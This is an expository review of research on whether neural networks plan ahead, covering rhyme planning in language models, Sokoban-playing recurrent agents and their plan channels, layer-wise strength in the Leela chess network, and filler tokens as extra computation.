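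*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which shares an author with the Claude study, used a different test on the Qwen-3 models and found little backward planning. It identified features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, then reversed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is a fairly good result for forward planning, since even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes in only 60% of couplets.

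To test for backward planning, the researchers took two versions of the second line, one the model had written normally and one it had written while steered towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete both lines. If the model had built the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to complete with it, but the model did equally well with both.

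The steered lines differed from the originals, and in the larger models they diverged sooner than random sampling would explain. Steering had therefore changed the words before the rhyme without making them lead to it any better. This result matters for the criterion for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, which requires earlier words to change but does not require the original words to have suited the planned one.

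Some evidence points the other way. Without steering, Qwen-3 completed its original lines with the original rhyme almost every time, but the steered lines only about 60% of the time. The original lines may therefore have been better preparation for their own rhyme. The real difference is probably smaller, though, because the researchers used only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly.

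The same study shows how a model can rhyme without planning. Qwen-3 writes most of the second line with little influence from the rhyme. Near the end, features that signal the approaching end of the line become active and make the model attend to the first line, from which it retrieves the rhyme sound. When the researchers amplified these features early in the line, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed in fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

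Gemma-2-2B seems to do something similar with the carrot couplet, the prompt that provided the best evidence of planning in Claude. It continued with a good rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* checked its predictions for the words before *habit* and found no feature that met the criterion for planning. Features for *habit* mattered only at the final word, where the model combined information about sounds with the sense of compulsion in "had to grab it".

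### Plans a few words long

The evidence for backward planning is more consistent when the planned word is close. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 correctly chose *an* in more than 80% of cases where the noun required it. When it completed "Someone who handles financial records is", features for *accountant* were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made *an* less likely. Multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get the article wrong.

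When the researchers changed the planning features but held all other features fixed, the effect on *an* was much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those for writing an article, rather than the feature for *accountant* favouring *an* directly because the model represents the two words in similar ways.

*What's the plan?* found the same kind of effect in question answering. Steering a model from *eye* towards *heart*, for example, also made it more likely to write *a* instead of *an*. This worked in all 23 models. In a harder task, the researchers gave Gemma3 27B a problem in which 4 of 7 keys had been lost, and steered it towards the answer 1. It then continued "Now there" with *is* in 93% of cases, and gave the number as 1 in 58%. When they added *is* to the prompt without steering, it never answered 1, so the steering must have carried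 some information about the number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong in this example. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced *is* only 9.4% of the time.

Experiments with code give similar short-range results. In one exercise, Gemma-2-2B had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. It began by writing `digits`, the name of the list, so that it could call `sort` on it next. When researchers suppressed the features for *sort*, the model began with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

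Qwen-3 14B sometimes has features for a word slightly further ahead, such as *night* before it writes "in the night". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used such features to steer the opening sentences of children's stories. At best, 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

One experiment in that study had a result similar to one from Sokoban, where a probe could predict the next box but editing the prediction hardly affected the agent. The researchers asked language models to continue a story by introducing an animal. A probe on activations at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would choose, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. The researchers then replaced all activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched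 to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The text before the animal also gave little sign of preparation, since a phrase such as "a small, curious" suits many animals besides a fox.

### Why the studies disagree

*What's the plan?* describes implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models with only a billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* concludes that even large Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead. Both tested Qwen-3 on couplets, so the choice of models can't fully explain why their conclusions differ. The studies also changed different things and counted different outcomes as success.

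| Study | Models | Edit | Evidence of success on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for whole words, at the line break | The line ends in the injected word; earlier words change in examples |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Features for a later token, wherever they are active | The later token disappears and earlier ones change |
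| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between rhyme families, at the last word or line break | The new rhyme appears, and the line suggests it without its context |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for rhyme sounds, at the end of the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the new line suits it better than the old one |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | All activations, at the last word or line break | The new rhyme appears |
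| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Open models in seven combinations with transcoders | Transcoder features, at varying positions | The target rhyme appears |

*What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui both found that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, while Qwen3 and Llama models rely on the last word. They disagree about whether relying on the last word counts as planning. *What's the plan?* counts it because steering at that word also changes the words before the rhyme. Ma and Rui reserve the term *planning site* for positions where the activations cause the rhyme, and look for one at the line break.

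Whether an experiment uses steering or patching matters less than whether it edits whole activations or selected features. Ma and Rui repeated their patching experiment with steering vectors and got the same pattern in all three of the largest models, with even higher rates at Gemma-3-27B's line break (85% to 95%). Editing transcoder features can only change what the transcoder has captured, so a failed edit of this kind is weaker evidence that a plan is absent than a failed edit of whole activations. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and the edits may have left part of the original rhyme in place.

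The studies also looked for different kinds of plan. Lindsey and colleagues injected particular words, whereas most of the work on open models changed only the rhyme sound. *What's the plan?* tried steering between *night* and *light* at the line break, but this changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. These models may plan a rhyme sound without choosing a specific word. The paper suggests that planning for specific words may need a larger model, such as Claude, but the comparison is based on only a few prompts.

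Most of the disagreement over Qwen-3 probably comes from how the two papers measure backward planning. *What's the plan?* tests whether a line suggests its rhyme more often than chance, so slight preparation in the last few words is enough for a positive result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests whether a new line suits a new rhyme better than the old line does, but it steers the model strongly towards that rhyme in both cases, which could hide a small difference between the lines. Both results would fit a model that prepares weakly and late.

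Ma and Rui did not measure backward planning. Their listed prompts include the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which leaves the model less of the line to adapt. Their result for Gemma-3-27B shows that the model uses information stored at the line break, but that information could be only a copy of the rhyme sound, kept there until the last word (a form of pre-caching).

### A goal word compared with a route

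At most, these experiments show that a model holds a goal word or sound over one line and chooses some of the words before it to fit. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the model held the goal over about eight tokens.

Editing the DRC's plan showed more than editing a language model's planned word. After researchers added the first step of a new route to the DRC's plan, a probe could decode the rest of the route on squares they hadn't edited. When researchers changed the planned last word of a couplet, the language model wrote a line that ended with the new word. Nobody in these studies decoded the words in between before the model wrote them, so there is no evidence that it had planned them as a sequence. It may choose each one as it comes, influenced by the planned last word.

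The steps in writing a couplet also depend on each other far less than those in Sokoban. One wrong push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, but a line of verse can usually reach a given rhyme from almost any beginning, even if the ending is clumsy. A couplet therefore can't test whether a model works out a long chain of dependent steps, as in Blocksworld or chess. A closer equivalent of the Sokoban test would need text with at least two planned steps, the second depending on the first. Researchers would edit the model's activations to change the first planned step, then check whether the second changed to match before the model had written either.

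The evidence for search is weaker still. Claude had features for both *rabbit* and *habit* at the line break, and suppressing one made the other more likely. Two candidate words can compete in this way without the model evaluating the lines that would lead to them. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes related work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who found that models' activations preserve information about correct continuations that the models don't use. It cautions that this information may reflect what the model knows about the task or what the decoder has learned to reconstruct, and need not come from comparing alternatives as the model writes.

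Larger models may plan further ahead, but size alone doesn't seem to determine how far. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in these experiments, does not use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. Training may matter more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that in ordinary training a model always sees the correct earlier words, so even if it fails to predict *an*, it still sees *an* before predicting the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, and it can lose the reward if it prepares a line badly. The Qwen-3 models can reason in writing before they answer, but the researchers turned this off for the couplets. None of the six studies compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on long problems, which would be the most direct test of this explanation.

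## Giving the network more time to compute

If a network builds its plan by repeating a computation, more repetitions on the same input should improve both the plan and the result. A network that applies a fixed rule should gain nothing, because it has nothing left to compute after applying the rule. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network, and Guez and colleagues did so years before anyone decoded a plan from a DRC. They expected extra time to matter most in games like Sokoban, where a player can't undo a mistake.

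Five DRC networks trained on ordinary levels each played the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. For up to ten steps at the start of each level, the network's chosen actions were replaced with ones that did nothing. The success rate rose by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM, which has recurrence but no grid of memory, did not improve, so carrying a state from step to step isn't enough to benefit from extra time.

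### Six thinking steps

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on their own DRC(3,3). With six thinking steps, which add 18 ticks or 54 layers, it solved an extra 4.7% of medium-difficulty validation levels. Since it solves 76.6% of these levels without extra time, this would bring it to about 81%. The success rate fell slightly between 6 and 16 steps. In their paper on path channels, they give the same 4.7% for ten presentations of the first position and seem to credit it to the 2019 study by Guez and colleagues, which reports only a rounded 5%.

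Much of the gain came from avoiding early, greedy pushes. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps later when it had the extra time. It also placed the second and third boxes later, but the fourth sooner. In one such level, the agent without thinking time first pushed the wrong box one square to the right, then blocked a second box while trying to push a third to its target. With thinking time, it pushed the third box first, which left room for the other two.

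Part of this benefit may come from merely delaying bad pushes, since the agent can't make a disastrous push during the six forced thinking steps. But even without thinking time, the agent took more than six steps on average to place its first box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this that the extra time must have led to a better solution in many levels.

A network could also improve with time because information takes time to cross the board, so a rule of thumb that depends on a distant wall might need several ticks to work. Taufeeque and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation. Each layer receives a summary of the whole board, which gives information a faster route. The ResNet also takes in a larger area of the board in one forward pass than the DRC does, yet it plays worse. They consider this evidence weak, and it is, because a summary of the whole board doesn't give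 a square the wall's exact location.

Extra time has limits on larger boards too. The trained DRC can play only on 10×10 boards, because its final fully connected network has a fixed size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes for the next action, which work on a board of any size, and tested the modified agent on levels made for human players. In most collections, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat, but more steps did not. One level required 128 thinking steps, while the agent solved another with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more. The team also built levels that require pushing boxes along a zigzag corridor. The agent solved these up to 15×15, but it could not solve the 16×16 version with any number of thinking steps. More repetitions apparently do not help if the network cannot maintain a route that long.

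### The plan from tick to tick

To see what changed inside the network when extra time raised the success rate, Bush and colleagues forced their agent to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels and applied their 1×1 probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 rose over the ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's path and the boxes' routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network. They also found that the decoded routes grew longer, and that the plan improved across the three ticks of an ordinary game step.

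These scores compare the decoded plan with what the agent went on to do, so they would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. The rise in the scores shows that the plan was still forming, and the higher success rate shows that it tended to end up better.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan decoded from a ResNet, which keeps no state between steps, does not improve as a level goes on. The DRC's improvement therefore isn't just a result of later moves being easier to predict.

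Bush and colleagues also asked when the benefit appears during training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps of play, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, and copies without a well-formed plan representation did not reliably benefit from extra time. One would expect this if the agent uses the time to improve its plan. However, many abilities improve together early in training, so a correlation across copies of one agent can't establish that better plan representations caused the greater benefit.

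With longer training, the benefit from thinking steps stops rising with the agent's success rate. In the network of Taufeeque and colleagues, most of this benefit had appeared after 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, it levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, while the agent's success rate without extra time kept rising, from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at 2 billion. They suggest that the agent had learned better rules for when to take its time. A network that benefits little from extra computation may therefore still be planning, and may have learned to have its plan ready when it needs it.

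### Pacing

At the start of some levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent walks in a circle without touching a box, which they call *pacing*. A four-step circle gives the network 12 more ticks to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. However, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, and because training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, the circle also lowers their value by about 11%.

The team recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. The team also made the agent take $N$ thinking steps whenever it was about to walk a cycle of $N$ steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, reported that 82% of cycles disappeared. The paper itself reports that the agent avoided another cycle 98.8% of the time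 in the $N$ steps after a real cycle, compared with 82.4% after $N$ thinking steps, so thinking steps are a good but imperfect substitute for walking. In at least 60% of levels, the agent also followed the same path for the next 30 steps or more as it had after the real cycle.

If the agent paces because its plan isn't ready, its plan should be worse than usual when a cycle begins and improve during the cycle. The team checked this with the box-direction probe on hard levels. Because plans generally improve as a level goes on, the team paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not pacing.

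| Hard levels | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plan's F1 score rose 60% faster when the agent was pacing in cycles, but it also started lower and so had more room to improve. During cycles, the score started 48.9 points below a perfect 100 and closed about 2.0% of that gap per step. Outside cycles, it started 31.9 points below and closed about 1.9% per step, so the plan improved at almost the same rate relative to the gap. The difference in starting scores is better evidence, because it shows that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor.

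Taufeeque and colleagues describe most pacing as deliberate, but the agent may instead be undecided. If it always follows whichever plan is strongest, and that plan keeps changing, it will sometimes turn round and walk back. Something like this happened on a simple level they built with two equally good paths. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. Indecision would also explain why cycles begin when the plan is poor and why thinking steps remove them. The team could not decode whether the agent was in a cycle, which fits indecision slightly better than deliberate pacing.

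A retraining experiment counts against indecision as the only explanation for the pacing. The original agent had to move at every step, so the team trained new agents that could also stand still, for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. Agents with a smaller penalty stood still more often, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant. An agent that paced only out of indecision would have had less reason to replace pacing with standing still. However, the agents' success rates ranged from 60% to 70%, so they may have differed in other ways.

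The team also points out that the ResNet almost never paces, which suggests that training can remove the habit. But a network without memory tends to repeat its moves when it returns to the same position, so it may never leave the cycle. Training therefore discourages cycles much more strongly in the ResNet than in the DRC, where a cycle adds only a few steps.

### Comparison with A* search

If the DRC uses its extra time to search, it should need more time on levels that require more searching. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much searching each level requires of the A* algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly *expands* the most promising one, generating every position one step away. It ranks positions by the number of steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps remaining. Their estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target,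 counted in squares and ignoring walls. For each level, they counted the positions A* expanded before it found a solution.

The team compared this number with the number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve the same level, and found at most a weak correlation. The number of thinking steps was related to solution length, as levels that the agent could solve only with more time had longer optimal solutions on average.

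These results make it unlikely that the DRC searches the way A* does, but they are weaker evidence about search in general. The number of positions A* expands depends heavily on its estimate of the remaining distance. On a level where walls force a long detour, the estimate is far too low, and A* expands many positions that only look close to the goal. Different levels would be difficult for a network with better estimates. A* also examines positions one at a time, while the DRC updates every square at once. If the DRC extends several routes in parallel, a square or so at a time, the time it needs will depend mainly on the routes' length and much less on the number of alternatives. The link with solution length is consistent with this, although levels with longer solutions may simply be harder for any player.

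Even the small DRC(1,1) solved more levels when given thinking steps, and its decoded plan improved. However, the additional levels it solved did not have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that its capacity for planning is limited and that extra time can't make up for it.

### Stopping Leela early

Researchers can't give Leela extra thinking steps, because it produces the same output each time it sees a position, and its 15 layers have different weights, so there is no single step to repeat. They can only test the effect of less computation, by measuring how well Leela would play if it stopped at an earlier layer.

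Sandmann and colleagues used their version of the logit lens to turn the activations after each layer (numbered from 0) into a separate chess player. In a tournament, each pair of players played 200 standard openings twice, swapping colours, and every player always made its top-ranked move. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against it.

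| Stopped after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rose quickly up to layer 5, then by only 89 points over the next five layers. The last three layers added 1,151 points, more than all the earlier layers together. Ratings from Lichess games showed a similar late rise. The rise was clearest on the hardest puzzles, where the success rate improved up to 24.8 times as fast in the late layers as in the middle ones.

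A network that gradually refined one plan should also rank moves more and more as it does in the end. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings of the same moves. If the rankings put $C$ pairs of moves in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The rank correlation $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The $\tau$ between each layer's ranking and the final one stayed near 0 through the middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. Leela's probabilities were about as concentrated in early layers as in late ones, but on different moves.

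For example, in one puzzle with a checkmate in two moves, Leela's input encoding favoured queen moves and its early layers favoured captures. By layer 9 the top choices were checks, and at layer 12 the top choice was a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output, and all the intermediate choices would have lost. In other puzzles, such as the forgotten ones, the right move appears earlier and later layers override it.

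This doesn't look like the steady improvement of the DRC's plan, but the two measurements differ. The DRC uses the same weights on every tick, so its activations keep the same format and one probe can read them throughout. The logit lens reads each of Leela's layers through an output head trained only on the final one, so it misses any information stored in another format. Jenner and colleagues' patching and probing experiments found the third move in layers 10 and 12, yet Leela's ratings when stopped at those layers are only 1082 and 1356. Leela may therefore look ahead gradually in its middle layers and turn the result into a choice of move only near the end. Measuring its strength at each layer shows when information reaches the output but can't settle how the network arrived at it.

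### Filler tokens in language models

A language model that answers immediately has one forward pass to produce the first token of its answer. Researchers can give it more computation by placing *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between the question and the answer. The filler contains no information about the question, but the model computes a vector for each filler token in every layer and can use all of these vectors to produce the answer.

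Unlike a thinking step, filler does not increase the serial depth, which is still limited by the model's number of layers. Fifty dots give the model 50 more positions at which to compute in parallel, whereas 50 thinking steps would add 450 layers to the DRC's chain. This is true even if the model writes the dots itself, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

Extra tokens can help a model by giving it more positions at which to compute. If a question asks for the sum of two numerical facts, the model could recall each fact at a different position and add them in a later layer. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites theoretical work by Pfau, by Merrill and Sabharwal, and by London and Kanade, which suggests that extra tokens widen the range of problems a transformer can solve. It also cites Goyal and colleagues (2024), who introduced pause tokens and found that they can improve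 reasoning.

Results on existing models are mixed. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested open models on tasks with known intermediate values, including sums of two recalled facts and short chains of equations. Neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2 had reinforcement learning for written reasoning. On sums of two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, so a longer prompt alone doesn't produce the gain. Because a causal model can't use those positions to work on a question it hasn't reached yet, the gain seems to require computation on the question.

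Other tasks show no gain or even a loss. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests several kinds of filler on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All of them helped with counting variables, but none helped with an arithmetic task on which the model scored close to zero. On four-digit multiplication, where the model was right about 90% of the time, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to almost zero. The names probably changed what kind of text the model was continuing, rather than using up its capacity to multiply. The paper concludes that some filler works partly by shifting the model's behaviour in this way. A gain from filler could have the same cause, so a gain alone doesn't prove hidden computation.

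The choice of filler matters in smaller models too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested the effect of adding various tokens to multiple-choice questions. For the small model SmolLM, full stops worked best on one benchmark and line breaks on another. More than 64 padding tokens severely harmed every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which did best with them, probably because it uses its end-of-text token for padding. Small models tended to gain from almost any filler, and Qwen2.5-14B gained much less than the others. With so many combinations of token, number of tokens and benchmark, the best result for each model will partly reflect chance.

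*Think Fast* (2026), the broadest test, estimates the longest tasks, measured by the time people need for them, that frontier models can solve without written reasoning. Adding between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens as filler had no measurable effect across its benchmarks. The few exceptions on single benchmarks were inconsistent. On a test of whether a model can track a person's false belief, filler helped GPT-5.4 but made Anthropic's Opus models worse.

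Both *Think Fast* and *Reading Between the Dots* used counting as filler, so the type of filler doesn't explain why their results differ. The tasks probably matter more. A model can divide the work of recalling two facts between positions, while many benchmark questions may need a longer chain of steps or knowledge that the model lacks. The prompts also differed. The study of DeepSeek and Kimi included five worked examples with filler, whereas the frontier models got only a sentence explaining what the filler was for.

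Repeating the question worked better than filler in *Think Fast*, with moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. The causal order of attention could explain this. The opening words of a question can't attend to the words after them, but every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Repeating the question also leaves the serial depth unchanged.

None of these experiments tested for a plan. Recalling two facts and adding them takes more than one step, but it doesn't require the model to represent a later word and prepare for it. A closer equivalent of the Sokoban test would add filler at the line break of a couplet, then check whether a probe decodes the rhyme better and whether the model's second line leads up to it more clearly. That test still wouldn't cover longer chains of dependent steps. For those, the model has to write out its reasoning or, in looped language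 models, run the same layers again.

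## Working out the planning algorithm from the weights

Probes and edits show that the DRC holds a plan and acts on it, but they don't explain how the network forms the plan. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by examining the weights through which each part of the network's state affects the others. The revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, was published at ICLR in 2026. The account is partial, but it covers the main steps from the picture of the board to the next move.

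### The channels that hold the plan

The team inspected all 96 channels in the DRC's three layers, guessed what each one represented and tested the guesses. They sorted the channels into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
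| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | The agent is on this square and will move in the channel's direction |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The same, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 *path channels*, and the other groups contain 37 channels. A researcher can see where the network plans to push a box by reading the box-movement channels directly, without training a probe. But most channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the team had to realign them, and some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative number. Below, "positive" means the sign a channel uses for a planned move.

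To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's activations, first from the present board alone and then from the board and the moves that followed. Adding the moves raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.21 to 0.66 for box-movement channels, but only from 0.71 to 0.77 for entity channels, as one would expect. For the unlabelled channels it rose from 0.16 to 0.40, so some of them probably carry information about the plan too, and the boundary between the 59 and the 37 is not sharp.

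A plan can use the same square twice, as when the agent pushes one box right from a square and, 15 steps later, pushes another box down from it. The network keeps the two moves in separate channels. *Short-term* channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and *long-term* channels cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. Until the agent makes the first push, the short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down" on that square. After the push, the suppression ends and "down" transfers from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The DRC therefore represents roughly when a box will leave a square, although probes for an ordered list of actions had found almost nothing.

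### Removing and editing the plan

If the plan is in the path channels, the agent should play badly when those channels can't carry information from one step to the next. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of channels at every step with the activations the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. The channels could still respond to the board but could not build on computation from earlier steps.

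On medium-difficulty levels, doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Since the path channels might matter more simply because there are more of them, the team also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. These relative reductions would leave the agent solving about 32%, 69% and 45% of levels, down from the usual 76.6%. The agent can still solve about a third of these levels without a plan that lasts from step to step, perhaps because it forms a new short plan at each step.

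The team then edited the channels on 10,000 game steps to make the agent take a different action. An edit counted as successful if it worked for any alternative action, as in the best-case measure for probes.

| What the edit changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
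| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the agent probe | 20.7% |

The team concludes that probes mix the path channels with others that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement results support this well. For boxes, the difference is smaller than it looks, because the margins of error (2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe) overlap. The agent-movement score is probably too low, because the team included steps on which the agent was pushing a box. These channels affect the next action only when it isn't.

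### From the board to a route

The encoder starts the plan by giving the network the first and last squares of possible routes. It has two convolutional layers with no nonlinearity between them, so their weights can be combined with those of the next layer into single filters that each cover nine by nine squares. These filters respond to the agent, boxes and targets, and activate path channels on nearby squares.

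*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the segments. A kernel is the small convolutional filter that connects one channel to another. For the channel that means "push right", a simplified update along one row of the board is

$$R'_s = f R_{s-1} + b R_{s+1} + e_s$$

where $R_s$ is the channel's activation on square $s$, $f$ and $b$ are positive weights, and $e_s$ is the encoder's input, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. (The real update multiplies several gates together and keeps the result within bounds.) A box pushed right from square $s-1$ arrives on square $s$, so the forward weight $f$ marks $s$ as the next square to push from. The backward weight $b$ does the reverse and extends a route from a target towards a box. The kernels thus contain part of a *transition model*, meaning information about how an action changes the position, although the designers gave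 the agent no such component.

Other kernels let a route turn, for instance by activating "down" on the square where a push to the right ends. Their weights are much smaller, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it. Each kernel extends a route by only one square, but path channels in all three layers contribute, so a route can grow by several squares in a game step. On a 20×20 level, routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. This gradual growth fits the finding that extra thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions.

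The same kernels remove bad routes. If a route runs into a wall, $e_s$ makes the activation there negative. Since $f$ and $b$ are positive, the value stays negative as it travels back along the route, and it cancels the route. If $b = 0.8$, a value of $-1$ at the wall subtracts 0.8 from the square before it and, one update later, 0.64 from the square before that. The team calls this backtracking, although the network doesn't return to a saved position as a conventional search program would.

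When two routes for the same box remain, a *winner-takes-all* mechanism selects one. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions subtract from one another, so the strongest grows and the rest weaken. Long-term channels don't take part, so a plan for later isn't suppressed by the present one.

Finally, the network turns the boxes' routes into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, one square up. The agent-movement channels also extend their own paths between the agent and the boxes. The local next-action channels pick out the direction on the agent's square, the pooled channels copy it across the grid, and the output network reads it from those. After the move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and boxes and removes the completed step from the plan.

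### Two equal routes

Suppose a box is on a1, the target is c3 and there is a wall on b2. Open floor surrounds the nine squares from a1 to c3, so the agent can walk around to push the box from any side.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | box | floor | floor |
| b | floor | wall | floor |
| c | floor | floor | target |

The agent can get the box to the target by pushing it right, right, down, down or down, down, right, right. The encoder activates "right" and "down" on a1, where the box is. It also activates "down" on b3 and "right" on c2, the two squares from which one push would move the box onto the target.

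One extension completes both routes. The forward weights copy "right" from a1 to a2 and "down" from a1 to b1. The backward weights copy "down" from b3 to a3 and "right" from c2 to c1. The routes conflict only on a1, where "right" and "down" are both active.

Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations of "down" and "right" on a1, both starting at 0.5. Each reinforces itself and subtracts half of the other:

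$$d' = 1.6d - 0.5r \qquad r' = 1.5r - 0.5d$$

These weights are made up for illustration, with an upper limit of 1 on each activation. They give "down" a slight advantage, as the real kernels do.

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The small advantage grows until the value for "right" at a1 turns negative. The forward weights then carry this negative value to a2 and along the rest of the upper route, leaving only the lower route.

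Taufeeque and colleagues saw the real network behave similarly on a level with two equally good routes. By the sixth tick, it had chosen "down" as the box's first direction. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This confirms the kernels' role on a level built so that only the tie-break distinguishes the routes.

### Tests of pruning and of route length

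The team tested pruning on the 20×20 level. A route growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ended at another wall. Negative activations spread back from there to the junction. Another branch then took over and led to a solution. When the team forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the first branch survived and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

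They repeated this on 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned square had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square was negative. If the negative neighbour caused the loss, making that neighbour positive should prevent it. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The team says this is because negative values in short-term channels also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism and from rules for avoiding deadlocks. That is plausible, but the cause of about half of the sudden losses in those channels remains untested.

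Another experiment examined why the agent usually takes the shorter route. The agent might represent the length of each route and compare them, or shorter routes might win because they connect first. The team set the network's starting state to contain two unfinished routes, one of 13 pushes and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route, which had the stronger activation when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. On this level, at least, the network had no preference for a short route as such.

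### Strengthening the kernels on larger boards

The account also explains why the DRC could not solve the 16×16 zigzag level, however long it thought. It also fails on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions of the level used to test pruning. In the largest version, the team saw the activations fade as the route grew, until the plan stopped after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, where it rarely needed a longer route.

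They therefore multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, which they call *weight steering*. With a factor of 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the other level up to 40×40. Taufeeque and colleagues report a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level in their main text, but in an appendix they report 1.2 and show that 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. The appendix value is more likely to be right.

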